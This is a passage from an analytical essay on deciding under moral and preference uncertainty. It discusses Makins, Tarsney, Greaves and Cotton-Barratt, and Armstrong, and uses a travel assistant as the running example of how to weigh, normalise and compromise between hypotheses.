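The most probable reward usually did better in Choi and Kim's grids. The demonstrators there behaved optimally, so a program that allowed for mistakes had inaccurate credences. The program also estimates the mean from random samples, which adds some error.

### The need for a common scale

Averaging payoffs across hypotheses makes sense only if a point means the same under each. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins describes a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that scores a gift to a malaria charity at 1,000 and a gift to her family at 10, and 0.6 in a theory of special obligations that scores the charity gift at 40 and the family gift at 60. The charity gift has an expected value of 424,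 and the family gift has an expected value of 40.

Multiplying both of the second theory's scores by 100 doesn't change how it ranks the options or which gambles it recommends, so by the standards of the first section it is still the same theory. But the charity's expected value is now 2,800 and the family's is 3,604, so the winner should give the money to her family. Any multiplier above 33 has this effect, and nothing in either theory determines which multiplier to use. Makins calls this the Scale Problem and distinguishes it from the Reference Problem, which is that theories may measure different kinds of thing, such as welfare and respect for rights.

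Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* illustrates how arbitrary the exchange rate can look. Someone is torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, and can kill one person to save several others. If hedging is possible, there must be some number of lives at which killing becomes appropriate, but it is hard to see why that number would be seven rather than six or twelve.

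Tarsney nevertheless thinks that some theories have enough in common to be comparable. His character Clara is certain that pleasure has moral value but unsure whether beauty does too. She has credence p in a theory that counts only pleasure and 1 − p in a theory that counts both. Tarsney defines a hedon as a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton as the amount of beauty that the second theory treats as equal in value to one hedon. The expected value of an option O is then:

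EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

If p is 0.6, an option with 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons has an expected value of 18 and beats one with 15 hedons and no aesthetons. The method works only if a hedon matters equally under both theories. Tarsney admits that this can fail, for instance if Clara would accept the pleasure-only theory as an objective truth but the other only as a description of what people happen to value. He concludes only that some moral theories are comparable, so the existence of others that aren't is no reason to give up hedging altogether.

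For the travel assistant, money could replace pleasure as the common unit. Suppose a nature lover would pay €300 to swap the flat for the cabin, and a city lover would pay €300 for the reverse. If a euro matters as much to this traveller whichever preference they have, the two columns of the table share a scale. The assumption about euros could be wrong, but it is much easier to check than an exchange rate between lives saved and the wrongness of killing.

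*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys other proposals for comparing moral theories. Jacob Ross starts with judgments about what would be reasonable in particular cases and works back to the exchange rates that would justify them. MacAskill has compared choiceworthiness to electric charge, a real quantity that people can measure in different units. Jennifer Carr's proposal doesn't use theories. The agent assigns credences directly to the possible answers to how choiceworthy an option is, then averages the answers, weighted by those credences. The survey finds significant objections to all these proposals but is fairly optimistic that a solution exists.

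Another difficulty arises when a moral theory only ranks options, because a ranking gives no amounts to average. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that many credible theories are like this. Consider giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. A theory that only ranked these could not express that the third is much worse than the second, while the second is only slightly worse than the first. The paper suggests that such theories may instead have imprecise payoffs, covering a range of numbers. However, a rule for imprecise payoffs may permit many options, and for theories that do only rank, it may exclude only dominated ones.

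MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule when theories only rank the options, which can give a different result from maximising expected value. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) describes an official choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full one during a pandemic, with credences of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a social-justice theory and 0.2 in a libertarian theory. With one set of invented payoffs, the full lockdown has the highest expected value, at 31 against 26 for each alternative. With the same credences but scores of 3, 2 and 1 for first, second and third place, the partial lockdown wins with 2.3, against 2.0 for the full one and 1.7 for none, because the ranks don't show how strongly the social-justice theory favours a full lockdown. Van de Poel points out that adding ranks across theories is itself a kind of comparison between them.

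### Normalisation and the grant table

When theories share no content, an agent can still impose a common scale by rescaling their payoffs. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range in each decision, so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0:

normalised payoff = (payoff − lowest payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

Another method gives every theory's payoffs the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The agent divides each theory's payoffs by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. MacAskill and colleagues use this method for theories that have meaningful payoff differences but no common unit.

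Both methods make the scale depend on the set of options over which the agent measures the spread. Abdullah's four grant applications, from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, show how much this can matter. The cash transfers, leaflets, disease eradication and migraine research were worth 10, 20, 15 and −50 if all creatures count, and 10, 0, 9 and 0 if only humans do. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views and gives each the same range. His scores depend on whether the migraine application arrives:

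| Application | All creatures count (three options) | Only humans count (three options) | Average (three options) | All creatures count (four options) | Only humans count (four options) | Average (four options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Disease eradication | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
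| Migraine research | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the migraine project switches Abdullah's choice from disease eradication, the compromise between the two views, to the cash transfers, even though the migraine project is plainly inferior and he would never fund it. Its payoff of −50 widens the all-creatures range from 10 points to 70. Disease eradication's advantage over cash transfers under that view therefore shrinks from 0.5 to 0.07, while its disadvantage under the humans-only view remains 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range produces the same reversal.

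Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across options on the Pareto frontier. This excludes the migraine project, so disease eradication wins again. But a small change in the payoffs can reverse this result. If the project helped humans slightly more than the cash transfers do, with a payoff of 10.1 under the humans-only view, it would be on the frontier, and the cash transfers would win again, by 0.92 to 0.91.

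Measuring the spread across every conceivable option would avoid this dependence on which applications arrive, but Tarsney notes that many theories, including most forms of consequentialism, have no highest or lowest conceivable payoff. He also repeats Andrew Sepielli's objection that Lockhart's version changes the exchange rate from one decision to the next, and so can lead an agent to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse under every theory than an available alternative.

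Equal ranges can also erase the difference in stakes that made averaging attractive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who slightly prefers the taste of meat and has 60% credence that eating it is fine and 40% credence that it is on a par with cannibalism. If the only options are a meat dish and a vegetarian one, range normalisation gives the dishes scores of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, so the person eats the meat.

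Abdullah may not need to normalise. Both of his views are forms of utilitarianism that count human welfare, and the cash transfers are worth 10 under each. If a unit of human welfare has the same value under both, he can use the original figures under Tarsney's method. Disease eradication then has an expected value of 12, compared with 10 each for the cash transfers and the leaflets, whether or not the migraine application arrives.

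### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Sensitivity to stakes becomes a problem when the stakes have no limit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, over a billion times the number of humans. Suppose a sentient insect would matter as much as a person. Then even a one-in-a-million credence that insects are sentient makes their expected importance more than a thousand times that of humanity. Heiyau devotes nearly all her time and money to insects, though she believes this is almost certainly pointless. Philosophers call this fanaticism or swamping.

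One reply is that the problem has little to do with moral uncertainty, because an agent that maximises expected utility under ordinary factual uncertainty is also vulnerable to tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. Some philosophers conclude that payoffs must have an upper limit, and others that people may assign zero credence to outlandish possibilities. Nick Beckstead argues that avoiding this vulnerability, known as fanaticism, also has a drawback, because any rule that does so must sometimes reject an arbitrarily large improvement in a good outcome to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a fault at all.

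These replies show the objection is not decisive, but they don't make Heiyau's choice look sensible. Infinite payoffs are a more serious problem, because an option that is infinitely good under one theory and infinitely bad under another has an undefined expected value.

This problem is much less likely to arise when the uncertainty is about one person's holiday. If every payoff lies between 0 and 10, a hypothesis with a credence of 1% can change the gap in expected value between two trips by at most 0.1. A larger effect would require something much more serious, such as a 1% chance that the traveller has an illness that would make a stay in the mountain cabin fatal. Few people would call an assistant fanatical for taking that into account.

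### Makins's proposal

Makins traces the problems of scale, ranking and swamping to a single source, which is that the payoffs come from the moral theories. Decision theory usually starts from what the agent wants. He therefore proposes replacing a theory's own score for an option with the strength of the agent's desire for that option, on the supposition that the theory is true:

ED(a) = Σ P(T) × d(a | T), summed over all theories T

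Here P(T) is the agent's credence in theory T, and d(a | T) is how much the agent would desire action a if T were true. Suppose that if the impartial theory were true, the lottery winner would desire the gift to the malaria charity at 50 and the gift to her family at 30. If the theory of special obligations were true, she would desire them at 40 and 60. The charity's expected desirability is 44 and her family's is 48, so she gives the money to her family. The impartial theory's score of 1,000 no longer determines her choice, because her desires wouldn't be that strong even if the theory were true.

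The proposal also covers moral codes that have no numbers or rankings, such as the Ten Commandments. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend the truth about his terrible singing can suppose that lying is forbidden and then consider how much they would want to avoid the lie.

Richard Bradley has argued that it is confused to compare desires across different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which one judges and not part of what one judges. Makins answers that people make such comparisons easily. For example, they find a trip to the beach more appealing if it is sunny than if it rains. A second objection is that the rule is too lenient on selfish people. Makins accepts that they may deserve moral criticism, but says his rule is only about choosing effective means to one's ends.

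That defence is reasonable, but it limits what the proposal achieves. A fully conscientious lottery winner wants to care about each theory's verdict exactly as much as it deserves, but she still has to work out how much that is, which was the original difficulty. The proposal suits the holiday example better, provided the desires are the traveller's and not the assistant's. A natural way to fill in the table is to ask how much the traveller would want the cabin if they love nature.

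### Whether to hedge morally at all

Harman, Weatherson and Brian Hedden deny that moral uncertainty should guide action. Besides Weatherson's complaint about motive, their case depends on a difference between moral and factual ignorance. As van de Poel summarises Hedden's argument, facts about the world may be impossible to know, and people are not to blame for being ignorant of them through no fault of their own. Moral facts can in principle be known, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse.

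Van de Poel replies that a serious person who has to act now may be unable to reach a truth that is accessible in principle. If they have already tried as hard as they can to settle the question, it is unclear what else they should do to avoid blame. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that many people share the intuition that moral ignorance never excuses. Sepielli answers the charge of fetishism by saying that caring about rightness as such may be worth accepting if it is the only way to take moral uncertainty seriously.

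There are also positive arguments for hedging. MacAskill and Ord point out that people don't adopt separate decision theories for uncertainty about the weather, elections and financial markets, so anyone who wants a special rule for morality has to justify it. Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) starts from the idea that the rational choice depends on what one believes about the value of one's options. If so, moral beliefs affect which choice is rational, even when they are held with less than full confidence.

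The two sides may partly be answering different questions. Someone who knows the miners are in shaft A can truly say that blocking A would be best, even though the rescuers, who don't know this, are right to block neither shaft. Similarly, the correct moral theory may determine which act is right, while what is reasonable for a person who doesn't know that theory depends on their credences. This would not satisfy a philosopher who thinks being reasonable in this sense has no moral importance.

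Ittay Nissan-Rozen's 2015 paper *Against Moral Hedging* makes the more technical objection that nobody can plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at once. The argument relies on a principle he calls Standard Dominance. MacAskill and colleagues respond that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and is unsure how risk-averse they are morally required to be should not find that principle plausible.

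Van de Poel accepts that moral uncertainty matters but rejects maximising expected choiceworthiness as a way for governments to handle it. A government that imposes a lockdown owes its citizens reasons, and a calculation that combines three theories doesn't supply them. He considers the reply that people already accept decisions justified only by procedure, such as a majority vote, and answers that this calculation has no democratic standing.

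He is right that a table of numbers would be a poor answer to an angry public. But an agent that hedges can often give a reason in words. Devon, who chose the tofu curry, can say that he gave up a slightly nicer meal because there was a fair chance that eating the fish would be seriously wrong.

The complaint about motive and the argument about blame don't apply to the travel assistant, because the traveller's wishes are not a moral question. The demand for reasons does apply, but the assistant can easily meet it by explaining that the traveller had a 40% chance of hating the cabin.

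### Neglected wishes and easy ones

Two further problems concern how a program arrives at its credences and payoffs, which makes them more serious for an assistant than for a moral philosopher. Programs that learn what people want often favour simple hypotheses, either by design or as a side effect of the learning method, but people's wishes are often complicated. A traveller may want somewhere quiet that also has enough to keep a teenager entertained and a fast train home in case a parent falls ill. A program that penalises complexity could give this hypothesis a credence of 0.02, divide the rest between "nature" and "city", and then maximise expected value correctly using bad inputs.

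If the true wish is not on the program's list of hypotheses, it has zero credence and gets no weight in the average. The remedy is to correct the credences or widen the list. If neither is possible, the program might do better to weight the hypotheses more equally than its credences do, although this won't help with a wish that isn't on the list.

The other problem is that averaging favours wishes that are easy to satisfy. Suppose the assistant has ten hours to improve an itinerary. It has a credence of 0.3 that the traveller wants to see as many famous sights as possible, in which case each hour of adding sights is worth 3 points. It has a credence of 0.7 that they want to come home rested, in which case each hour of making the trip more restful is worth 1 point. An hour on sights has an expected value of 0.9 points and an hour on rest has 0.7. To maximise expected value, the assistant spends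 all ten hours on sights, although it thinks the traveller probably wants a rest.

If the points reflect how much the traveller would really gain, this is the right decision, for the same reason that Devon was right to choose the tofu. But the 3 may only reflect that sights are easy to count. This danger grows with the number of hypotheses. Among hundreds of candidate wishes, a few will be reasonably credible and also happen to allow very high scores, and most of the effort will go to these. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

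Range normalisation would stop this. The assistant can achieve at most 30 points for a sightseer and 10 for someone who wants to rest. If both maximums count as 1, it spends all ten hours on rest. However, rescaling would also remove a real difference in stakes, as it did for the person choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish. Before normalising, a developer therefore needs to know whether the high scores come from the traveller's wishes or from how the program counts points.

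## How the available actions decide whether hedging is possible

Accurate credences and a sound common scale don't help an agent compromise if none of its options is a good compromise. In the holiday example, whether the assistant should book the town depends on how the town's payoffs compare with those of the cabin and the flat. This comparison is easiest to see on a graph.

### Options as points

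Draw one axis for each hypothesis. The horizontal axis shows the payoff if the person wants nature, and the vertical axis shows the payoff if they want a city. The cabin is then the point (10, 0), the flat is (0, 10) and the town is (m, m). If p is the credence in nature, all the points (x, y) with the same expected value lie on a straight line:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = constant

Raising the constant slides the line away from the origin without changing its slope. To maximise expected value, the agent slides the line outwards and picks the last option it touches. The credence p sets the slope. When p is close to 1, the line is nearly vertical and touches the cabin last, and when p is close to 0, it is nearly horizontal and touches the flat last.

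The straight segment from the cabin to the flat passes through (5, 5). If m is above 5, the town lies beyond this segment, and the line touches it last for any credence in nature between 1 − m/10 and m/10. That range is 0.3 to 0.7 at m = 7 but only 0.45 to 0.55 at m = 5.5. If m is below 5, the line always touches the cabin or the flat last, so the town is not the best choice at any credence.

A town can be the best choice without suiting both kinds of traveller equally. If it is worth a to a nature lover and b to a city lover, it lies beyond the segment whenever a + b is more than 10. A town at (9, 2) has the highest expected value when the credence that the traveller is a nature lover is between about 0.47 and 0.67. At 0.6, it is worth 6.2 and the cabin is worth 6. A town at (5.5, 5.5) has the same total but is worth only 5.5.

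Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, derive the same condition for two partners choosing a restaurant. One ranks Italian food first, English second and Chinese third, and the other has the opposite ranking. Each partner scores their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0, and they score the English restaurant at t₁ and t₂. If both partners count equally, the English restaurant is the efficient choice when t₁ + t₂ is more than 1. If the first partner has the larger weight, λ, the condition is:

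λ × t₁ + (1 − λ) × t₂ > λ

This condition is the same as the one for booking the town, except that the partners' weights replace the credences. Unlike a single traveller, though, each partner can gain by pretending to like the compromise less than they do. Börgers and Postl prove that, in their model, no rule can both make honesty each partner's best strategy and always choose the efficient restaurant, though their calculations suggest that the best achievable rules lose surprisingly little efficiency.

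David Pearce proved a general version of the point about the segment in 1984. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* (Zimper, 2005) restates his result, which is that an option is best for no credence exactly when some lottery over the available options beats it under every hypothesis. (Both works are about games, where the hypotheses are opponents' possible moves.) If a lottery beats the town under every hypothesis, it also beats the town on average, whatever the credences. At least one trip in the lottery must be as good on average as the lottery itself, so that trip beats the town too. Conversely, suppose that no lottery beats the town under both hypotheses. Then some straight line through the town has every lottery on or below it, and the slope of that line gives a credence at which the town is best.

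So an option can lie on the Pareto frontier and still never maximise expected value. If the assistant can't toss a coin, the town at m = 4 is an example.

This affects developers who train a system on a weighted sum of several objectives. *SURF* (2026) describes why weighted sums are appealing in practice for balancing criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness in language models. If the best available moderate system lies in a dent in the frontier, no choice of weights will produce it. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation and compares the weighted sum with a search method that can reach such points. In an experiment on reducing bias in models trained on census records, both methods produced similar frontiers, so dents seem to have mattered little there, but the search method needed fewer settings to cover much of the frontier.

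### Tossing a coin

If the assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between the cabin and the flat, the average payoff is 5 under either hypothesis, but the traveller still gets either the right trip or the wrong one, and neither is worth 5. The coin also makes a wasted holiday, the outcome a cautious assistant wants to avoid, more likely. The chance is 50% with the coin and 40% if the assistant books the cabin.

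Arguably, this shouldn't matter. Gambles define the scores, so tossing the coin is exactly as good for the traveller as a town with m = 5. Anyone who thinks a dull but safe town is clearly better than the coin probably thinks the town should have a higher score.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reach a similar conclusion about charity. In their example, James can give to a poverty charity or an animal charity and is unsure how to weigh the two causes morally. Many people in his position want to split the money. Suppose that, under each moral theory, every euro given to its cause is equally valuable. Then a rule that uses only James's average payoff under each theory ranks splitting the money in proportion to his credences equally with giving the whole sum to one charity, chosen by a coin weighted by those credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as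 happy with the coin toss. They infer that either the value of each extra euro isn't constant, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one charity, even if it feels better.

They also consider a defence of tossing a coin, which is that if thousands of donors share James's doubts and each of them tosses one, the money as a whole ends up divided. They object that this confuses how to act under moral uncertainty with how to coordinate a large group. The defence also wouldn't help a travel assistant with 1,000 clients, each of whom wants nature with probability 0.6. Booking cabins for everyone would please about 600 of them, compared with about 500 if the assistant tossed a coin for each client.

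Randomising looks worse when the stakes are higher. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. The bystander has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it. Under one rule the paper discusses, a lottery decides which theory to follow, and each theory's chance of winning equals the bystander's credence in it. George then has a 10% chance of being killed by someone who is 90% sure that killing him is wrong. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The paper also offers a version without a draw, in which the bystander does whatever the lottery would most probably have selected. This saves George, but in a case like his it amounts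 to betting on the more probable theory.

Tossing a coin makes more sense when the agent serves several people. If the assistant tosses one for the coach party, the 40 passengers who want a city get the same chance as the 60 who want nature, and some would call that fair. This reason doesn't apply to a single traveller, because the assistant is only choosing between two guesses about the same person's tastes. Some worst-case rules also favour a coin toss, if they are applied to the average payoff over possible tosses rather than to the payoff from the actual result.

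### Armstrong's two-square robot

Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that it can be right to ignore the less probable hypothesis completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good guide to what people want once someone pursues it too hard.

A robot moves along a short row with a special square at each end. Under one reward function, it earns 1 for every turn it spends on the left square. Under the other, it earns 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot has credence 0.501 in the first and 0.499 in the second, and it will never learn more. To maximise expected value, it should go left and stay there forever, even though its credences differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

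Armstrong defends this by asking what people would agree to before they knew the robot's credences. Someone who wants the robot on the right square would then know only that their reward function is equally likely to be the more or the less probable of the two. They should accept a policy of following the more probable one, because it gives them an even chance of getting everything, or 0.5 per turn on average. A robot that shuttled between the two squares would give them less than 0.5, because it earns nothing while it crosses the middle. Someone who wants the left square should accept the policy for the same reason, and either person would object only after learning that their reward function was the less probable one.

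As Armstrong notes, the same reasoning supports following the less probable reward function, or one picked at random. All three policies give each person an average of 0.5. The argument therefore shows that committing to one square is better than wasting turns crossing, but it gives no special reason to trust the credences. Accurate credences add a very small advantage. If the reward function the robot considers more probable is correct 50.1% of the time, following it gives an average of 0.501.

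The premise that each reward function is equally likely to be the favourite is much less safe. If the right-hand function represents a complicated wish, of the kind that learning methods tend to underrate, the robot may rate it as more probable in only 20% of the cases where it is the true one. Following the favourite then gives the person with that wish an average of 0.2 per turn, while a robot that spent long, equal periods on each square would give them nearly 0.5, so they would be right to refuse a robot that follows the favourite. Armstrong accepts this, and thinks the hardest part of the problem is making sure that the true reward function is on the list and has a fair probability.

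The agreement also depends on the action set. Armstrong adds two shared squares, which pay something under both reward functions:

| Square | Payoff per turn if the left reward is correct | Payoff per turn if the right reward is correct | Expected value at credence 0.501 in the left reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Shared, better for the left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 |
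| Shared, better for the right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5998 |

The robot should now go to the first shared square and stay there. That square remains the best choice until the credence in the left reward reaches 0.625. The robot still maximises expected value and has the same credences as before, but it now compromises because a better square is available.

The shared squares also reduce the harm from errors in the credences. With only the two original squares, the frontier is flat, so changing a credence from 0.501 to 0.499 moves the robot from one end to the other, and the person who wanted the left square gets nothing instead of 1 per turn. The shared squares round the frontier, so the same change moves the robot only to the neighbouring shared square, and that person gets 0.5 per turn instead of 0.7.

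Armstrong also considers squares where one reward function gains and the other loses. One square gives 1.5 if the left reward is correct and −0.1 if the right reward is correct, and another gives the reverse. The robot should go to the first square, which has an expected value of about 0.70, even though this leaves the person who wanted the right square worse off than if the robot had done nothing. By the standard of prior agreement, that person should also have accepted this, because the two outcomes average 0.7.

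If the robot can reach all of these squares, it should ignore the shared ones. They are still on the Pareto frontier, but their payoffs add up to 1.2, while the new squares' payoffs add up to 1.4. The shared squares now lie below the line between the new extremes, like a town with m below 5. A good compromise can stop being worth choosing, without getting any worse, when a more extreme option becomes more rewarding.

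### Dividing a resource

In many choices, an agent can divide money, time or effort in any proportion, so it has a continuous range of options rather than separate ones like trips or squares. Whether it should divide the resource depends on how much value each extra unit adds.

Suppose a donor has credence p that one cause is the valuable one and 1 − p that another is. The donor gives a share x of the money to the first cause and 1 − x to the second. If u(x) is the good that a share x does, the expected value is:

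EV(x) = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(1 − x)

With linear returns, u(x) = x, so each euro adds p to expected utility if given to the first cause and 1 − p if given to the second. At p = 0.6, the donor should give everything to the first cause. The possible splits lie on a straight segment, and the best split is at one end.

With diminishing returns, the donor should divide the money so that the last euro adds the same expected value in each cause. If returns follow a square root, so that four times the money does twice the good, the first cause's share x satisfies x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))². At p = 0.6 the ratio is 1.5² = 2.25, so the first cause gets 69% of the money. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, the ratio is p/(1 − p) and the first cause gets 60%.

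| Credence in the first cause | Share with linear returns | Share with square-root returns | Share with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.8% | 90% |

On the graph, the square-root splits form a quarter circle that bulges outwards, so each slope of the sliding line touches it at a different point. With logarithmic returns, the best split matches the credences exactly, but only because of the shape of that curve. The principle that splits should always be proportional to credences is a separate idea.

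If the travel assistant could divide a week between the hills and the city, and each kind of traveller's enjoyment grew with the square root of the nights spent in the place they preferred, it would book about five nights in the hills and two in the city. This split seems sensible for someone whose tastes are unclear, and it follows from the ordinary expected-value formula without an added term for caution.

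Armstrong gives his robot very mild diminishing returns to show how little it takes to change the policy. After n turns on a square, the next turn there yields 1/(log n + 1). He also discounts later turns slightly so that a best policy exists. The robot should then keep returning to both squares forever, as long as neither of its credences is zero.

Mild diminishing returns ensure that the robot doesn't abandon either square for ever, but they don't produce a balanced division of its time within any useful period. At a credence of 0.99 in the left reward, the payoff on the left square has to fall to about a hundredth of its original level before the right square becomes worth visiting. With natural logarithms, that takes more than 10⁴² turns. Even at a credence of 0.6 and with no time lost in crossing, the robot should have spent about 1.65 million turns on the left by the time it has spent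 10,000 on the right.

Armstrong thinks diminishing returns explain much of the unease about the first robot. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. People who know this about their own values may be reading diminishing returns into a model that has only linear rewards.

A single agent's decision may be too small to run into diminishing returns. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that a private donor's gifts are so small compared with worldwide spending on a cause that doubling the gift doubles its effect. On that assumption, the donor can't increase expected value by splitting the money between causes. A large foundation has more reason to split its money, because its grants use up the best opportunities in a field.

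### When the middle is worse than either end

Doing half of each of two actions does not necessarily yield half the payoff of each. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a case called Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B, and water is rising. Completely blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither lets six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. Partly blocking both washes bricks and debris into the shafts and kills every animal.

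The rescuer is torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts for less. In the example it counts for a quarter as much:

| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Expected value at equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

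The compromise is to leave the bricks alone. Partly blocking both shafts is physically halfway between the actions the two views favour, but it is the worst option on both. A rescuer who divided the bricks between the shafts in proportion to the credences, as a donor might divide money, would kill all the animals.

The paper's table gives blocking neither values of 16 and 8 on the two views, although its survivor numbers come to 18 and 9. Blocking neither wins with 18 and 9, but with 16 and 8 its expected value is 12 and it loses to blocking B. The table counts a giraffe's life as worth 1 on both views, but if a canary's life is worth 1 on both views instead, Kagan's figures are four times as large. Blocking neither then still wins if the original values are 18 and 9, but loses to blocking A if they are 16 and 8. A compromise that does well enough compared with the extremes can be the best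 choice under different exchange rates between the views, while a slightly worse one may lose whichever unit the rescuer picks.

In a simpler case, an assistant is steering a boat towards a rock in the middle of a river, and its passenger prefers either the left channel or the right. Both channels are safe. Taking the preferred channel is worth 10 and taking the other is worth 8. Steering halfway between them hits the rock, which is worth −100 whatever the passenger prefers. If the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the passenger prefers the left, going left has an expected value of 9.2 and going right has 8.8.

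A program that averaged the two recommended steering angles would crash, but one that averaged the two reward functions, as the previous section described, would go left, because the rock also scores −100 in the average. Betting on the more probable preference is clearly right here, and the passenger can lose at most 2 points by it.

### Joining decisions together

An agent can sometimes create a compromise by considering two decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but strongly favours the extinction project. A common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless but strongly condemns the killing. These are the payoffs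 for the four combinations, with the utilitarian figure first:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The pair (9, 9) is almost the best possible result on both theories. It appears only in the combined table. If the payoffs of the two decisions add up, the separate choices look like this:

| Choice | Utilitarian payoff | Common-sense payoff |
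|---|---|---|
| Kill one | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| Let two die | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| Reduce extinction risk | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Support homeless people | −9.5 | 0.5 |

Each decision on its own has two options, and the theories disagree about which is better, so neither decision contains a compromise. Taken together, the decisions allow one because their relative importance differs between the theories. Jenny can follow the common-sense theory on the killing, which matters much more under that theory, and utilitarianism on the donation.

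If the theories share a scale, an agent that maximises expected value doesn't need the combined table. Letting two die has an expected value of 4.5, against −4.5 for killing one, and the extinction project beats homeless support by the same margin. The agent therefore reaches (9, 9) by taking the decisions one at a time, for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95. An agent that bets on the more probable theory never reaches that outcome. If Jenny becomes slightly more confident of utilitarianism, she kills one person and funds the extinction project, with payoffs of (10, −10), whether or not she considers the decisions together.

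Joining decisions matters most for rules that balance theories within each choice without putting them on a common scale. Under the bargaining rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each decision if she takes them separately, but chooses (9, 9) if she takes them together. They count this against the rule, because any boundary between decisions seems arbitrary and nobody can plan every choice in their life at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans an agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should compare all four. This gives a sensible answer for Jenny, but it makes the right choice depend on how many things an agent can keep in mind, and an AI system could presumably keep in mind many more than a person.

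Combining decisions doesn't always create a useful compromise. Suppose the travel assistant has to book two trips for the same person. Two cabins are worth (20, 0), two flats (0, 20), and one of each (10, 10), which is halfway between them. At a credence of 0.6 that the person prefers cabins, the assistant should still book two cabins, unless a second trip of the same kind adds less value than the first. Combining decisions helps in Jenny's case because the theories differ on what matters most.

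### Choosing what to permit

Some compromises are wrong on every theory that the agent takes seriously. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, describe an emergency in which ten people are drowning. Sue can kill a bystander to save all ten, mildly harm the bystander to save eight, or do nothing. A score of 0 means that an action is permissible, and lower scores mean worse wrongs:

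| Action | Consequentialist theory | Theory that forbids harming people |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save ten | 0 | −20 |
| Mildly harm one to save eight | −2 | −2 |
| Leave the bystander alone | −20 | 0 |

With credences of 0.51 and 0.49, the expected scores are −9.8, −2 and −10.2. Barry and Tomlin think Sue should choose the mild harm, even though she is certain that it is wrong. The case counts against betting and against the natural-sounding rule that one should always prefer an action that may be permissible to one that is certainly wrong.

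Minimising expected wrongness handles this case well but is too demanding in others. Sue has received $30,000. She is 99% sure that she may do as she likes with it, and has 1% credence that keeping any of it is a minor wrong. Giving it all away is the only option with no risk of wrongdoing, so the rule requires her to do that.

Barry and Tomlin argue that this ignores part of the permissive theory, under which Sue may give away the money but must have a choice. They compare this with two professors awarding a prize. One nominates student A, and the other nominates A, B and C jointly for their group work and would rather give no prize than give it to one of them alone. Anyone who gave A the prize because both professors listed A would misunderstand the second professor.

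One proposal is to score sets of permitted options instead of single actions. A permitted set contains the actions the agent may choose from, which can be fewer than the actions it is able to do. Each theory gives a set two scores. One is the average wrongness of the options in the set, because the agent will do only one of them. The other measures how badly the set restricts or overburdens the agent. The agent adds the two scores, weights the totals by its credence in each theory, and may then do anything in the set with the highest result.

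In their worked example, a strict theory with credence 0.4 permits only action A, and scores B at −1 and C at −20. A permissive theory with credence 0.6 allows all three. It gives a penalty of 10 if the agent may do only A, and a penalty of 2 if the agent may do only A or B. The scores are:

- A only: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−10) = −6
- A or B: 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−2) = −1.4
- A, B or C: 0.4 × (−7) + 0.6 × 0 = −2.8

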